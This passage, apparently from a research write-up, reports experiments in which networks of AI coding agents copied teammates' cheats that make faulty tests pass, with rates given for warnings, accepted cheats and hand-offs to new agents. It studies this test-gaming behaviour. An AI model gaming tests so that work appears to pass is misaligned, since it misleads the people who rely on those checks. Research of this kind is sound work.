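Here, accepting one bad part made later parts more likely to be bad in the same way, which the error formulas described earlier don't account for. They assume that each step fails independently or that copies share a fixed fraction of their errors. Vaid also found that bad parts tended to occur together in networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' code without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

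Warnings from honest teammates helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Handing the next problem to a new agent also reduced cheating. After an agent had seen an accepted cheat, the cheating rate on a new problem was 70% if the same conversation continued and 39% if a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. The latter is close to the 32% rate among agents whose first problem had no record of teammates' work.

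Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every problem contained a test that code couldn't pass without cheating. So the results don't show how often such cheating begins in ordinary work, where most tests are sound.
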